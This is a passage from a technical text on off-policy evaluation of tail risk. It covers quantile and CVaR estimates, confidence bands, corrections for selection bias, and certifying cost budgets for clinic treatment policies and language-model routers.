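Xu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning*, solve the same problem by simulation. They train a neural network that takes a context and an action and returns a mixture of normal distributions for the outcome. For each person and action, they draw 50 artificial outcomes from the mixture. The average of ρ over these draws can be computed for any q without refitting. Their estimate minimises

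Σᵢ { wᵢ × ρ(Lᵢ − q) + (1 − wᵢ) × m(xᵢ, q) },

where m(x, q) is the average of ρ over the draws for the target policy's actions. They work with rewards, but the formula is the same for losses. Five-fold cross-fitting keeps the model separate from the records it corrects.

Fifty draws per person are enough even in the tail. At the 99% level, 61% of people would have no draw beyond the quantile, but the noise averages out over the people in the log. In the fair-coin example, it adds about 1% to the variance. The shape of the mixture is a more serious concern. A mixture of normals can match any smooth density where there are data, but beyond the range of its widest component its tail is as thin as a normal curve's, so it can miss rare, very large losses.

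Another limitation is that the formula is not doubly robust when the target policy chooses actions at random. It uses the model's average over the target policy's actions, whereas the doubly robust estimate of the last section uses the prediction for the logged action. The two agree if the target policy always takes one action in each context. Otherwise, correct weights still give the right answer, but a correct model no longer compensates for wrong weights. When a weight is above one, the model's term also has a negative sign, so the objective can have several local minima.

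Xu and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated records whose rewards had heavy-tailed Student t noise. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals had roughly the right coverage at most quantile levels. The researchers also estimated the mean by averaging the estimated quantiles over all levels. With the heaviest tails, this estimate had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.595 for the usual doubly robust mean. With the lightest tails, the errors were 0.00037 and 0.00038.

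They tested the method on real data from an advertising experiment on a short-video platform, with three groups of 180,000 users and a heavy-tailed measure of user experience. They drew 1% of the users 1,000 times, estimated the results of four personalised policies, and compared them with a separate online experiment. The average of 999 estimated quantiles had a lower root mean squared error than the usual estimate for three of the four policies, and a slightly higher one for the fourth. It was also too low on average for all four, by 0.013 to 0.026, while the usual estimate was off by at most 0.008 in either direction. One would expect this of a method that gives less influence to the largest values. In an estimate of losses, the same error would make a policy look safer than it is.

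On the platform data, the confidence intervals covered the true 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles in 91% to 96% of samples. Xu and colleagues checked no other quantiles there, so these results do not show how the intervals would perform at the 99% quantile.

Two papers from 2026 also use one flexible function instead of a family of separate predictions. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* trains a network that returns any requested quantile, without assuming a mixture of normals. *Direct Doubly Robust Estimation of Conditional Quantile Contrasts* fits a function that maps an outcome without treatment to the outcome at the same quantile level with treatment.

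### Estimating CVaR directly

No loss function has CVaR alone as its minimiser, so CVaR cannot be fitted like a mean or a quantile. Fissler and Ziegel showed that such a loss function does exist for the quantile and CVaR together. Wei, Tan and He (2023), in *Estimation of Complier Expected Shortfall Treatment Effects with a Binary Instrumental Variable*, explain that methods based on this joint loss must solve a non-convex problem, with no guarantee of finding the best solution. The alternative is to estimate the quantile first, then CVaR.

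The doubly robust estimate of Kallus and colleagues follows this order. Let m(x, a) be a model's prediction of the average excess (L − q)₊ over a given threshold q, and m(x, π) its average over the target policy's actions. With q set to the estimated quantile,

estimated CVaR(α) = q + (1 / (n(1 − α))) × Σᵢ { m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × [(Lᵢ − q)₊ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

The sum has the same structure as the doubly robust estimate of the distribution function, with the excess loss in place of the indicator. The analyst can fit m by ordinary regression at the rough quantile q₀, as when estimating the quantile.

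Errors in q have little effect on the CVaR estimate. For exponential losses with mean 100, the true 99% quantile is 461. Using 481 or 441 raises the CVaR estimate only from 561 to 563. Wei and colleagues use this property to estimate treatment effects among people who take a treatment only when encouraged to. In their two-step method, the error of the quantile estimate only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), whereas the joint approach requires n^(−1/2). This allows flexible quantile models that converge slowly.

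The outcome model improves the CVaR estimate no more than it improved the estimate of the exceedance probability. In the fair-coin example with exponential losses and identical patients, even a perfect model lowers the variance of the 99% CVaR estimate by only 0.25%.

When patients do differ, the tails of their individual outcome distributions can guide treatment. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) estimates a doubly robust outcome distribution for each kind of patient, computes the CVaR with and without treatment, and picks the better option. In simulations with tail shares from 5% to 40%, the median shortfall from the best possible choice was close to zero, about a tenth of the shortfall with a simpler one-step method. However, these choices optimise the CVaR of each patient group, not the CVaR of the whole policy.

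## Confidence bounds on the tail

The large-sample variances from the last section are least reliable in the far tail, where records are scarce. Confidence bounds don't have to rely on them. For example, a 95% upper bound on CVaR is a number computed from the log that falls below the true CVaR in at most 5% of logs, whatever the loss distribution.

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one of five treatments, each with probability 1/5, and wants to evaluate a target policy that always gives the first. Its log has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 received the first treatment. Those records have weight 5 and all others have weight 0, so W and E₀[w²] are both 5. The average weight is exactly 1. No loss can exceed D = 100, and the losses under the first treatment all come from a schedule of standard fees.

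| Loss | Patients on the first treatment | Estimated probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 280 | 0.060 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 34 | 0.003 |
| 75 | 6 | 0 |

The worst 5% of the 2,000 patients are 100 people: 6 with a loss of 75, 34 with a loss of 50 and 60 with a loss of 30. The estimated 95% CVaR is their mean loss, 39.5, and the estimated 95% quantile is 30.

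### Bounding the error of the whole curve

Huang and colleagues (2021) start from the largest error of the estimated distribution function over all thresholds. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the CDF estimate clipped at one is nowhere further from the truth than

ε = √(8W² ln(4/δ) / n),

and also nowhere further than

ε = 4W ln(4/δ) / n + 2√(2 E₀[w²] ln(4/δ) / n).

The second is a Bernstein-type formula, which uses the variability of the weights as well as their maximum. Its main term has E₀[w²] where the first formula has W². For the clinic's log and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.14.

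The next step is to bound the error in the risk using the error in the curve. Huang and colleagues call a risk measure L-Lipschitz if changing the distribution function by at most ε at every threshold changes the risk by at most L × ε. For CVaR, L is D/(1 − α), the factor given in the last section, because dividing the exceedance curve by 1 − α magnifies an error of ε to ε/(1 − α) over a range of length D. For the mean, L is D.

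With ε = 0.14, the clinic's estimates have these margins of error:

| Quantity | Lipschitz constant | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | ±14 |
| 50% CVaR | 200 | ±28 |
| 95% CVaR | 2000 | ±280 |

The first formula gives a margin of about ±590 for the 95% CVaR. Losses run only from 0 to 100, so both margins are useless. Reducing the margin to ±10 would take about 7 million records.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) restates a 2007 bound by Brown in which the range of the losses is divided by the tail's share, which is D/(1 − α) here. A remark in the paper instead gives the constant for CVaR as D/α, which would be correct if α stood for the size of the tail, as it does in the paper's introduction. With D = 100 at the 95% level, anyone who copies the misprint would use 105 instead of 2000 and report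 a plausible-looking margin of ±15 that is 19 times too small.

Loose constants explain part of the width. If every weight were one, the first formula would give 0.059 for 10,000 records, while the classical inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW) for unweighted data gives 0.014. But better constants would still leave the bounds too wide. The minimax lower bound of Huang and colleagues (2022), described earlier, is a constant times √(E₀[w²]/n). The square root is 0.022 here, and multiplying it by 2000 still gives about 45. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* replaces the uniform weight bound with data-dependent quantities, but its bounds shrink at the same 1/√n rate.

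The main weakness is that a single ε has to cover every threshold. An error of 0.02 in the CDF matters little in the middle of the curve, but it is 40% of the probability in a 5% tail. The last section showed that no constant multiple of ε bounds the error in the quantile, but the CDF estimate still gives an upper bound on the quantile itself. With high probability, Q(α) is at most the smallest t at which the clipped CDF estimate reaches α + ε. The clipped estimate never exceeds 1, so with ε = 0.14 no threshold qualifies for a level above 0.86, and the bound on the 95% quantile is D.

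The doubly robust version has a looser bound. Huang and colleagues (2021) bound its error by √(72W² ln(8√n/δ) / n), which is 1.3 for this log. That is uninformative, because two distribution functions can never differ by more than 1. The proof does not use the quality of the outcome model, and Huang and colleagues leave a bound that does as an open problem.

One advantage of the method is that all the margins hold together with 95% probability, however many risk measures the clinic computes, because they all hold whenever the curve's error is at most ε.

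### Bounding one exceedance probability

A clinic with a fixed budget τ needs only one point on the curve. Bourigault and Bourigault bound the exceedance probability G(τ) with an inequality of Maurer and Pontil, known as an empirical-Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

G(τ) ≤ Ĝ(τ) + √(2s²ℓ / n) + 7Wℓ / (3(n − 1)), where ℓ = ln(2/δ)

and s² is the sample variance of the terms w × 1{L > τ}.

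For a budget of 30, which 40 of the 2,000 matching patients exceeded, the estimate is 0.020 and s² is 0.0996. With δ = 0.05, ℓ is 3.69, the square-root term is 0.0086 and the last term is 0.0043, so the upper bound is 0.033. Since this is below 0.05, the clinic can certify that the 95% quantile is at most 30, although the same log gave a CVaR margin of ±280.

The improvement comes from s², which depends only on the weights of the few records above the budget. If the inequality is applied to the CDF estimate at the same threshold, the variance is 3.94 instead of 0.0996, the upper bound on G(30) is 0.078, and the certificate fails.

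The last term protects against large weights that happen not to appear in the log. If no loss in the log exceeds the budget, the estimate and its sample variance are both zero but the bound is still 0.0043, so even then the clinic could not certify any level above 99.5%. To certify the 99% level, it could have at most 5 matching patients above the budget, while a policy exactly on the limit would produce 20 on average. At the 95% level it could have at most 68, compared with an average of 100.

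The term grows in proportion to W. If the logging policy had given the treatment to one patient in 75, W would be 75 and the term alone would be 0.065, too high to certify a 95% quantile from 10,000 records whatever the losses. A specialised method gives a tighter bound in simple cases. When every weight is 0 or 5, for example, the 40 exceedances among 2,000 patients are a binomial count, and an exact 95% upper bound is about 0.026. The empirical-Bernstein bound also works when the nonzero weights differ between patients.

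Like any limit on a quantile, the certificate does not restrict how large the losses above the budget of 30 are. It covers both a policy under which 3.3% of patients have a loss of 31 and one under which 3.3% have a loss of 100. The 95% CVaR is just under 31 for the first policy and (0.033 × 100 + 0.017 × 30) / 0.05, or about 76, for the second.

### Joining several thresholds into a band

Bounds at several thresholds do limit the size of the losses. Chandak and colleagues build a confidence band for the whole distribution function this way. They could not simply use the DKW inequality, because the steps of a weighted CDF have different heights and do not add up to one, and the records may come from different logging policies. Their construction has three steps:

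1. Choose some thresholds and give each a share of the permitted error δ.
2. At each threshold, compute a confidence interval for the distribution function, which is just the mean of the terms w × 1{L ≤ t}.
3. Fill the gaps using the fact that a distribution function never falls. To the right of a threshold the curve is at least that threshold's lower limit, and to the left it is at most its upper limit.

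If the shares add up to at most δ, the band contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. Chandak and colleagues then bound a risk measure by finding the curve inside the band that makes the measure largest or smallest.

They work with rewards, for which the cautious estimate is a lower bound, computed from the upper edge of the band around the distribution function. The clinic needs upper bounds on losses, which come from the band's lower edge, or equivalently from the upper edge of the band around the exceedance curve, G₊(t). Substituting G₊ for Ĝ in the plug-in formulas of the last section gives upper bounds on the quantile and CVaR, because no curve in the band lies above G₊ at any threshold, so none has a higher quantile or CVaR.

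The clinic can use the five fees as its thresholds, since it knew them before it saw any losses. Chandak and colleagues use an interval that does not require W, from earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, but any valid interval works. The next table uses the empirical-Bernstein bound with an error probability of 0.01 at each threshold, so ℓ = ln(200) ≈ 5.3.

| Threshold | Estimated exceedance probability | Upper bound from the exceedance estimate | Upper bound from the CDF estimate |
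|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.238 | 0.266 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.130 |
| 30 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.071 |

Bounding the tail at five thresholds instead of one raises the upper bound on the probability of a loss above 30 only from 0.033 to 0.036, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of thresholds. This is still below 0.05, so the 95% quantile is still at most 30. The bound on CVaR is the area under G₊(t)/0.05, capped at one. The capped ratio is 1 up to a loss of 30, then 0.73 up to 50, 0.26 up to 75 and 0.12 up to 100, so CVaR is at most 30 + 20 × 0.73 + 25 × 0.26 + 25 × 0.12, or about 54.

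| Quantity | Estimate | Upper bound from the band |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 30 | 30 |
| 95% CVaR | 39.5 | 54 |
| 99% quantile | 50 | 75 |
| 99% CVaR | 57.5 | 90 |

All four bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The 99% CVaR bound is close to the maximum loss because the worst 1% contains only 20 of the matching patients.

The second step also takes care when converting from rewards to losses, because the distribution function of rewards at a low threshold corresponds to the exceedance probability of losses at a high one. An analyst who applies the published formula directly to losses gets the bounds in the last column of the first table, which are all above 0.05. The 95% CVaR bound is then 100, the same as with no data.

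A band of constant width also gives a looser CVaR bound than one that narrows in the tail. Because the logging policy did not depend on the patients' characteristics, the 2,000 matching records are an ordinary sample from the target policy, and methods for unweighted data apply to them. Pariente and Indelman restate a bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller that lowers the empirical CDF by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) everywhere, places the missing probability at D and computes the CVaR of the resulting distribution. For 2,000 records the shift is 0.027, and the 95% CVaR bound is 78. At a loss of 75, the constant-width band allows an exceedance probability of at least 0.027, while the empirical-Bernstein band allows only 0.006.

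The analyst must choose the thresholds without seeing the losses being bounded. Otherwise the clinic could place one just above the largest loss in the log, where chance makes the curve look best. Chandak and colleagues suggest choosing thresholds by cross-validation to minimize the band's area. With a fixed set of thresholds, the band does not narrow to a single curve as the log grows, because its height between two thresholds stays as large as the true curve's rise between them. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

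### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval uses resampling instead of inequalities. The analyst draws a new log of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the CVaR. The analyst repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Chandak and colleagues use a version that corrects for bias and skewness. They report much tighter intervals than those from the band, but coverage isn't guaranteed, and each quantity needs its own interval.

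For the clinic's log, the large-sample variance formula puts a 95% bootstrap bound on the 95% CVaR at about 42, compared with 54 from the band. With 40 patients above the quantile, that is probably reasonable. The bootstrap fails when the log has no records of the losses that matter, because resampling cannot produce a loss that never occurred. In the last section's example of a 1 in 1000 disaster, 78% of fair-coin logs of 500 records contain no matching disaster. Every resample of those logs has a CVaR of zero, so the upper bound is also zero, and a nominal 95% bound is correct in at most 22% of all fair-coin logs of this size. In the logs without a matching disaster, the empirical-Bernstein bound on the disaster probability would be 0.034, which is correct but too high to be useful.

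### Bounds for a log that is still growing

All the methods so far assume that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose the clinic computes a bound after 10,000 patients, finds it inconclusive, and checks again after every further 1,000 until the policy passes. Each check adds another chance of wrongly passing the policy. If the clinic checked an ordinary interval of two standard errors after every patient forever, the interval would be certain to exclude the true value at some point. Bourigault and Bourigault warn that their certificate does not permit this kind of stopping.

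Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct a band that contains the true curve at all thresholds and all sample sizes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The clinic can therefore check the band as often as it likes and stop at any time. The logging policy can also learn from earlier patients, as long as it still chooses at random and records its probabilities. The method doesn't require a known maximum loss.

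The method does not require W either, and the weights can even be unbounded. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Nearly all the weights are 5, but W is 1000. With a log of 10,000 patients, the last term of the empirical-Bernstein bound would be 0.86. If the group made up 0.1% of patients, E₀[w²] would rise only from 5 to 6, so a bound based on the observed weights would hardly change.

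For the clinic's log, the formula allows an error of about 0.15 in the level of the 95% quantile. The bound on that quantile becomes informative only with about 100,000 records.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (October 2026) chooses its thresholds from the data as they arrive. Each new loss splits the gap between the two earlier losses on either side of it. For a given threshold t, let N(t) be the number of times that a new loss has split the gap containing t. This is also the number of comparisons needed to find t in a binary search tree built from the losses in order of arrival. Each split divides the permitted error between the two new gaps, at a cost of ln 2 in the bound. The weighted version gives, at every time and threshold together,

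F(t) ≥ [F̌(t) − κV(t)/n − (N(t) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (λn)] / (1 + κ).

F̌ is the weighted CDF estimate without the records that split the gap containing t, V is the sum of the squared terms in that estimate, and n is the number of records so far. The analyst fixes a number λ between 0 and 1 in advance, and κ is −1 − ln(1 − λ)/λ, or about λ/2 when λ is small. A smaller λ reduces the variance term but increases the last term. The best λ depends on the data, so the paper computes the bound for λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, divides the error probability among them, and keeps the tightest result.

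The full band needs only the earlier conditions on the weights, except that their expected value must now be one given the past. The patients may change over time and depend on one another. If they change, the band covers the average of the target policy's loss distributions up to the present, which may differ from next month's distribution. When losses arrive in random order, N(t) grows only with the logarithm of n, but a steady trend in the losses can make it much larger and the band much wider. The weighted band appears in only one simulated example, a single run of 10,000 records, so there is little evidence on its typical width.

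For the clinic's log at a budget of 30, this method bounds the exceedance probability at about 0.11 if the analyst happened to choose the best λ, and at about 0.14 with the whole series of values. These bounds are three to four times the 0.033 from the empirical-Bernstein bound, mostly because this method drops W. If weights have no known maximum, an upper bound cannot rest on the few records above the budget, because a record with an enormous weight and a large loss might not have occurred yet. The bound must instead rest on evidence that the records below the budget account for most of the probability, so it is subject to the noise in the CDF estimate. One advantage is that the bound stays conservative when overlap fails, because weighting then misses part of the target policy's probability, which can only lower the estimate of F(t).

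The table compares upper bounds, at δ = 0.05, on the probability of a loss above 30, which is estimated to be 0.020. Some bounds are one-sided and some are two-sided, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

| Method | Largest weight | Repeated looks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-curve bound, Huang and colleagues | Known | No | 0.16 |
| Single threshold, Bourigault and Bourigault | Known | No | 0.033 |
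| Band of Chandak and colleagues, with empirical-Bernstein intervals at five thresholds | Known; can be unknown with their own intervals | No | 0.036 |
| Bootstrap | Can be unknown | No; coverage approximate even for one look | 0.025 |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues | Can be unbounded | Yes | 0.17 |
| *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* | Can be unbounded | Yes | 0.14 |

A clinic that knows W and needs only a few looks can instead fix the schedule of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With ten looks at an error of 0.005 each, ℓ rises from 3.69 to 5.99 and the single-threshold bound at 10,000 patients rises from 0.033 to 0.038, still below 0.05. If the number of looks is open-ended, the clinic can give look number k an error of δ/(k(k + 1)), since these errors sum to δ over infinitely many looks. The bound then loosens slowly with each look,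 and the clinic must still set the dates without regard to the results. The clinic can also compare several candidate policies by dividing the error among them.

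## Choosing a policy and certifying its tail from the same log

The bounds in the last section hold for a target policy that the clinic chose before it looked at the log. A clinic often has several candidates and uses the log to choose among them. The chosen policy's estimated tail is then too low on average, and an ordinary certificate for it is wrong more often than stated.

### Why the winner's estimate is too low

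The same mechanism biases the CVaR estimate, where q is fitted to the particular log. Write Ĝⱼ for the estimated probability that candidate j's loss exceeds the budget, and Gⱼ for the true one. Each Ĝⱼ is unbiased, but the smallest of the K estimates can't exceed any of them, so

E[minⱼ Ĝⱼ] ≤ minⱼ Gⱼ.

The chosen candidate's true probability is at least minⱼ Gⱼ, so its estimate is too low on average. For example, if each of the clinic's five treatments exceeds the budget with probability 0.05, then with 10,000 patients and equal logging probabilities, each estimate has a standard error of 0.005 and the lowest of the five averages about 0.044.

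The bias is more dangerous when the log covers the candidates unequally. Suppose a clinic gave its standard treatment to 90% of 10,000 patients and each of ten experimental treatments to 1%. The loss exceeds the budget for 1% of patients on the standard treatment and 2% on each experimental one. Each experimental treatment has about 100 records and a 14% chance of having no losses over the budget. In 77% of logs, at least one of the ten has an estimated exceedance rate of zero, and a clinic that picks the lowest estimate switches to a treatment with twice the risk.

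The average weight and the effective sample size can look normal even when choosing and evaluating a policy on the same log badly biases the estimate. Bourigault and Bourigault construct an extreme case with as many actions as records, say 10,000 of each, and a logging policy that chooses uniformly. Every action exceeds the budget half the time. After seeing the log, the analyst picks the policy that chooses uniformly among the roughly 1,840 actions that appear exactly once and stayed within the budget. The estimated exceedance probability is 0, but the true one is 0.5. Yet the average weight is exactly one, no weight is above about 5.4, and the effective sample size is about 1,840.

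Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, measured the bias on language models. They compared 24 combinations of model, system prompt and sampling settings. A jury of three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100. In each of 500 repeated samples, they picked the configuration with the highest estimated 10% quantile, which corresponds to the 90% quantile of a loss. The estimate averaged 62.6, but the chosen configurations' true quantile averaged 60.7.

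### Splitting the log, or paying for every candidate

One correction is to choose the candidate using one part of the log and compute its bound on the rest. Because the choice does not depend on the second part, the bound for a single fixed policy applies, for any number of candidates and any method of choosing.

Splitting the log does not fix an estimate that relies on an outcome model alone. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the optimism persists if the model is biased. For instance, a search based on a normal curve favours treatments whose heavy tails the curve understates, and a second normal curve fitted to fresh records would repeat the mistake. Weighting the fresh outcomes avoids this.

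The other correction keeps the whole log and makes the bounds hold for all K candidates at once, by giving each an error probability of δ/K. In the empirical-Bernstein bound, ℓ becomes ln(2K/δ). If the chosen treatment has the figures from the last section, with 40 of 2,000 matching patients above the budget of 30, the upper bounds on its exceedance probability at δ = 0.05 are:

| Method | Upper bound |
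|---|---|
| One candidate, fixed in advance | 0.033 |
| Simultaneous bounds, 5 candidates | 0.036 |
| Simultaneous bounds, 32 candidates | 0.040 |
| Simultaneous bounds, 1,000 candidates | 0.047 |
| Choice on one half, bound on the other | 0.041 |

Halving n has about the same effect on this bound as doubling ℓ, so the break-even point is K = 2/δ, or 40 candidates. But the table doesn't account for the chance that half the log is too little to choose the right candidate. In simulations with 2 to 32 candidates, Bourigault and Bourigault found that splitting the log took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as a comparable method that used all of it.

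On real data, splitting the log increased the number of records needed by much more. RouterBench records the quality and dollar cost of five language models' answers to 36,481 prompts. A router is a policy that decides which model answers each prompt, and here the loss is the cost. Splitting needed 6.6 to 11 times as many records as the full-log method, because the router chosen on the first half was often just under the limit, and the second half was not enough to certify it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this weakness for average outcomes by choosing a policy partly by how likely the later test is to find a significant improvement over the old policy.

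Skipping the corrections is unsafe. In a simulation with 32 candidates that all slightly exceeded the limit, a rule that did not correct for its search or its tuning certified an unsafe candidate about 10% of the time, at a nominal 5%. With RouterBench routers just over the limit, a test that is valid for one candidate wrongly certified at least one router in 26% of logs with 32 candidates, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. No corrected method had a false certification rate above 0.8% in these RouterBench tests.

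### How much data a certificate needs

Bourigault and Bourigault also ask how much the answer depends on what the operator kept from the log. They consider K candidate policies, a single loss budget τ and a quantile level α. A candidate is safe if its loss exceeds τ with probability at most 1 − α. The procedure either names a candidate or returns "inconclusive", and the probability that it names an unsafe one must be at most δ. It must also reliably name a safe candidate when one exists, since otherwise it could always return "inconclusive".

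Their theorem concerns a deliberately simple family of problems. The logging policy takes each of K actions with probability 1/W, where W is at least K, and a dummy action the rest of the time. Candidate j always takes action j, and every loss is either zero or above the budget. Either all the candidates exceed the limit by a margin γ, or exactly one is below it by γ and the others are above it by γ. The margin is at most half of 1 − α. Up to constants, the number of records needed is

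W(1 − α) × log(K/δ) / γ² with the full log,

Wα × log(K/δ) / γ² with only the weighted in-budget indicators w × 1{L ≤ τ} for every candidate.

The theorem shows that an empirical-Bernstein bound achieves each rate, and that no procedure using the same data can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, even if it analyses all the candidates' indicators jointly.

The two rates follow from a rough count. Candidate j's action appears in about n/W records, so a margin of γ changes its number of exceedances by γn/W. With the full log, the analyst counts those exceedances directly, and the count has variance of about (1 − α)n/W. With only the indicators, the analyst counts the in-budget records of action j, and the variance is about αn/W. Setting the squared change equal to log(K/δ) times the variance gives the two rates. The logarithm accounts for both the confidence level and the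 search over K candidates.

For example, a clinic tosses a fair coin between tablets and injections for 10,000 patients and wants to certify a 99% quantile. Tablets exceed the budget for 0.5% of patients and injections for 1.5%. The full log has about 25 exceedances after tablets and 75 after injections, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. The reduced log has about 4,975 in-budget tablet records and 4,925 in-budget injection records, but each count typically varies by about 50 by chance. The other 100 or so records, in which both candidates' indicators are zero, are the exceedances, but the reduced log doesn't include which treatment those patients received.

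The ratio of the two rates is α/(1 − α), which is 19 at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level. In simulations with two actions, a margin of half the limit and exact tests, certifying the safe candidate at the 99% level with 90% probability took 6,800 records with the full information and 421,000 with the indicators. The indicators need no extra records if there is only one candidate and the log comes from that policy, because every record then matches and a zero indicator can only mean an exceedance.

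### Two totals that restore the certificate

In the simple family, it is enough to keep the number of times the logging policy took each action. Subtracting an action's in-budget records from its count gives its number of exceedances. The counts alone contain no information about risk because they depend only on the logging policy.

When weights vary between patients, two totals per candidate do the same job: the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights. An operator who has stored, for each candidate, the sums over in-budget records

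S_F = Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Lᵢ ≤ τ} and Q_F = Σᵢ wᵢ² × 1{Lᵢ ≤ τ}

needs only the totals over all records,

S_W = Σᵢ wᵢ and Q_W = Σᵢ wᵢ².

Every record is either within the budget or above it, so the sums over the exceedances are

S_E = S_W − S_F and Q_E = Q_W − Q_F.

The exceedance estimate and its sample variance are then

Ĝ = S_E / n and s² = (Q_E − S_E² / n) / (n − 1).

Substituting these two values into the empirical-Bernstein bound, with ℓ = ln(2K/δ), gives an upper bound U for each candidate, and these bounds hold simultaneously for all candidates. If several thresholds are fixed in advance, the K in ℓ is multiplied by the number of thresholds.

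For the clinic's treatment, S_W is 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 and Q_W is 2,000 × 25 = 50,000. The 1,960 in-budget records give S_F = 9,800 and Q_F = 49,000. The differences are 200 and 1,000, so Ĝ is 0.02 and s² is 0.0996, the same values as the full log gives. On real data, the reconstructed and direct bounds agreed to 14 decimal places.

The operator certifies every candidate with U ≤ 1 − α and may deploy the one with the best estimated quality. The tail certificate remains valid after this choice because the bounds hold for all K candidates at once. The winner's estimated quality is still subject to selection bias because the bounds don't cover it.

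The operator has to store the totals before discarding the individual records, and the totals can be used only for the candidates whose weights went into them. Evaluating a router proposed next year would require the original log.

### Routers and reasoning models

For the RouterBench experiments, Bourigault and Bourigault used 10,944 prompts to build the candidate routers and set the budgets, and drew logs from the remaining 25,537. The table gives the number of records needed for a 90% chance of certifying one of 32 routers at δ = 0.05. Both columns use empirical-Bernstein-type bounds. The largest weight is 5 when the logging policy picks uniformly among the five models, and it grows as the logging policy sends more prompts to a cheap default model.

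| Quantile level | Largest weight | From exceedances | From in-budget records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 95% | 5 | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 95% | 10 | 3,600 | 12,700 |
| 95% | 25 | 8,600 | 13,700 |
| 99% | 5 | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

The gap is smaller when the logging policy resembles the routers under test, because most weights are then close to one and add little noise to the in-budget sums. The gap also depends on ignoring the known mean of the weights. A betting method that uses this mean needed no more records than the corresponding exceedance method.

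With 3,640 uniformly logged records at the 95% level, the exceedance bound certified a router in all 300 simulated logs. The deployed routers had an average quality of 0.607, compared with 0.614 for the best router within the budget. The in-budget bound certified a router in 0.3% of the logs and otherwise fell back on the cheap default, for an average quality of 0.305. The most accurate router scored 0.779, but more than 90% of its requests went over budget.

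The second study used the number of tokens a model generates as the loss, a proxy for delay and cost. Seven configurations of open-weight models each answered 14,000 mathematics problems, giving 98,000 generations. Models that reason at length before answering produced a heavy tail, and about a tenth of the Qwen3 reasoning answers hit the cap of 8,192 tokens. For the 90% quantile, with a budget of 2,161 tokens and uniform logging, the exceedance bound needed 8,500 records and the in-budget bound needed 46,200. At the 95% level, neither in-budget method reached a 90% chance of certification with 98,000 records. The study omits the 99% level because no budget at that level separated the most accurate router from the safe default.

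In a separate check on new problems, Bourigault and Bourigault built one log in which each of 9,800 problems appeared once, with a randomly chosen configuration. They certified a router that mostly used the largest model without extended reasoning. The upper bound on its exceedance probability was 0.0968, under the limit of 0.10. On 2,000 held-out problems with fresh generations, the router exceeded the budget 102 times (5.1%) and answered 90.2% correctly. Using the same model with reasoning on for every problem would have exceeded the budget 53% of the time and been slightly less accurate.

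The held-out result is consistent with the certificate, but one log cannot show that certificates fail at most 5% of the time. The repeated simulations are better evidence, and in them the valid methods falsely certified at most 0.4% of the time. The new problems came from the same two collections as the logged ones, so the held-out check does not test whether the certificate holds for other kinds of request.

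### Other ways to certify a choice

Testing every candidate at level δ/K is stricter than necessary when several are clearly safe. Shihab and colleagues use Holm's procedure, which tests the candidate with the strongest evidence of safety at δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. This is valid because, if m candidates are unsafe, at least m candidates remain when the procedure first tests an unsafe one. The level is then at most δ/m, so by a union bound the chance that any of the m passes at that level is at most δ. A clinic could apply the same procedure to weighted exceedances at a single budget.

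In the language-model tests, Holm's procedure certified an average of 10.8 configurations per trial, compared with 7.4 for the equal division. The configuration with the highest mean score ranked 18th of 24 on the 10% quantile. Choosing by certified quantile instead raised that quantile by 15.5 points and lowered the mean score by 3.8 points. The method needs no importance weights because every configuration answers the same prompts, whereas a clinic cannot try every treatment on the same patients. It bounds only the jury's scores, so it does not guarantee a limit on harm to users.

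Counting candidates is impossible when a learning algorithm searches a continuous family of policies. Bourigault and Bourigault handle this with a PAC-Bayes bound. The analyst fixes a starting distribution over the family before seeing the log, learns a new distribution from the log, and deploys a policy that draws a member from the learned distribution for each request. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the analyst learns,

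G(τ) ≤ [Ĝ(τ) + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (λn)] / (1 − λW/2).

G and Ĝ are averages over the learned distribution, KL is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting distribution, and λ is a number between 0 and 2/W, fixed in advance. Choosing one of K equally likely candidates gives KL = ln K. For the clinic with five candidates and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.033. W must bound the weights of every policy in the family, not only those of the learned mixture. In the case with 10,000 actions, W is 10,000 even though the mixture's largest weight is 5.4, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

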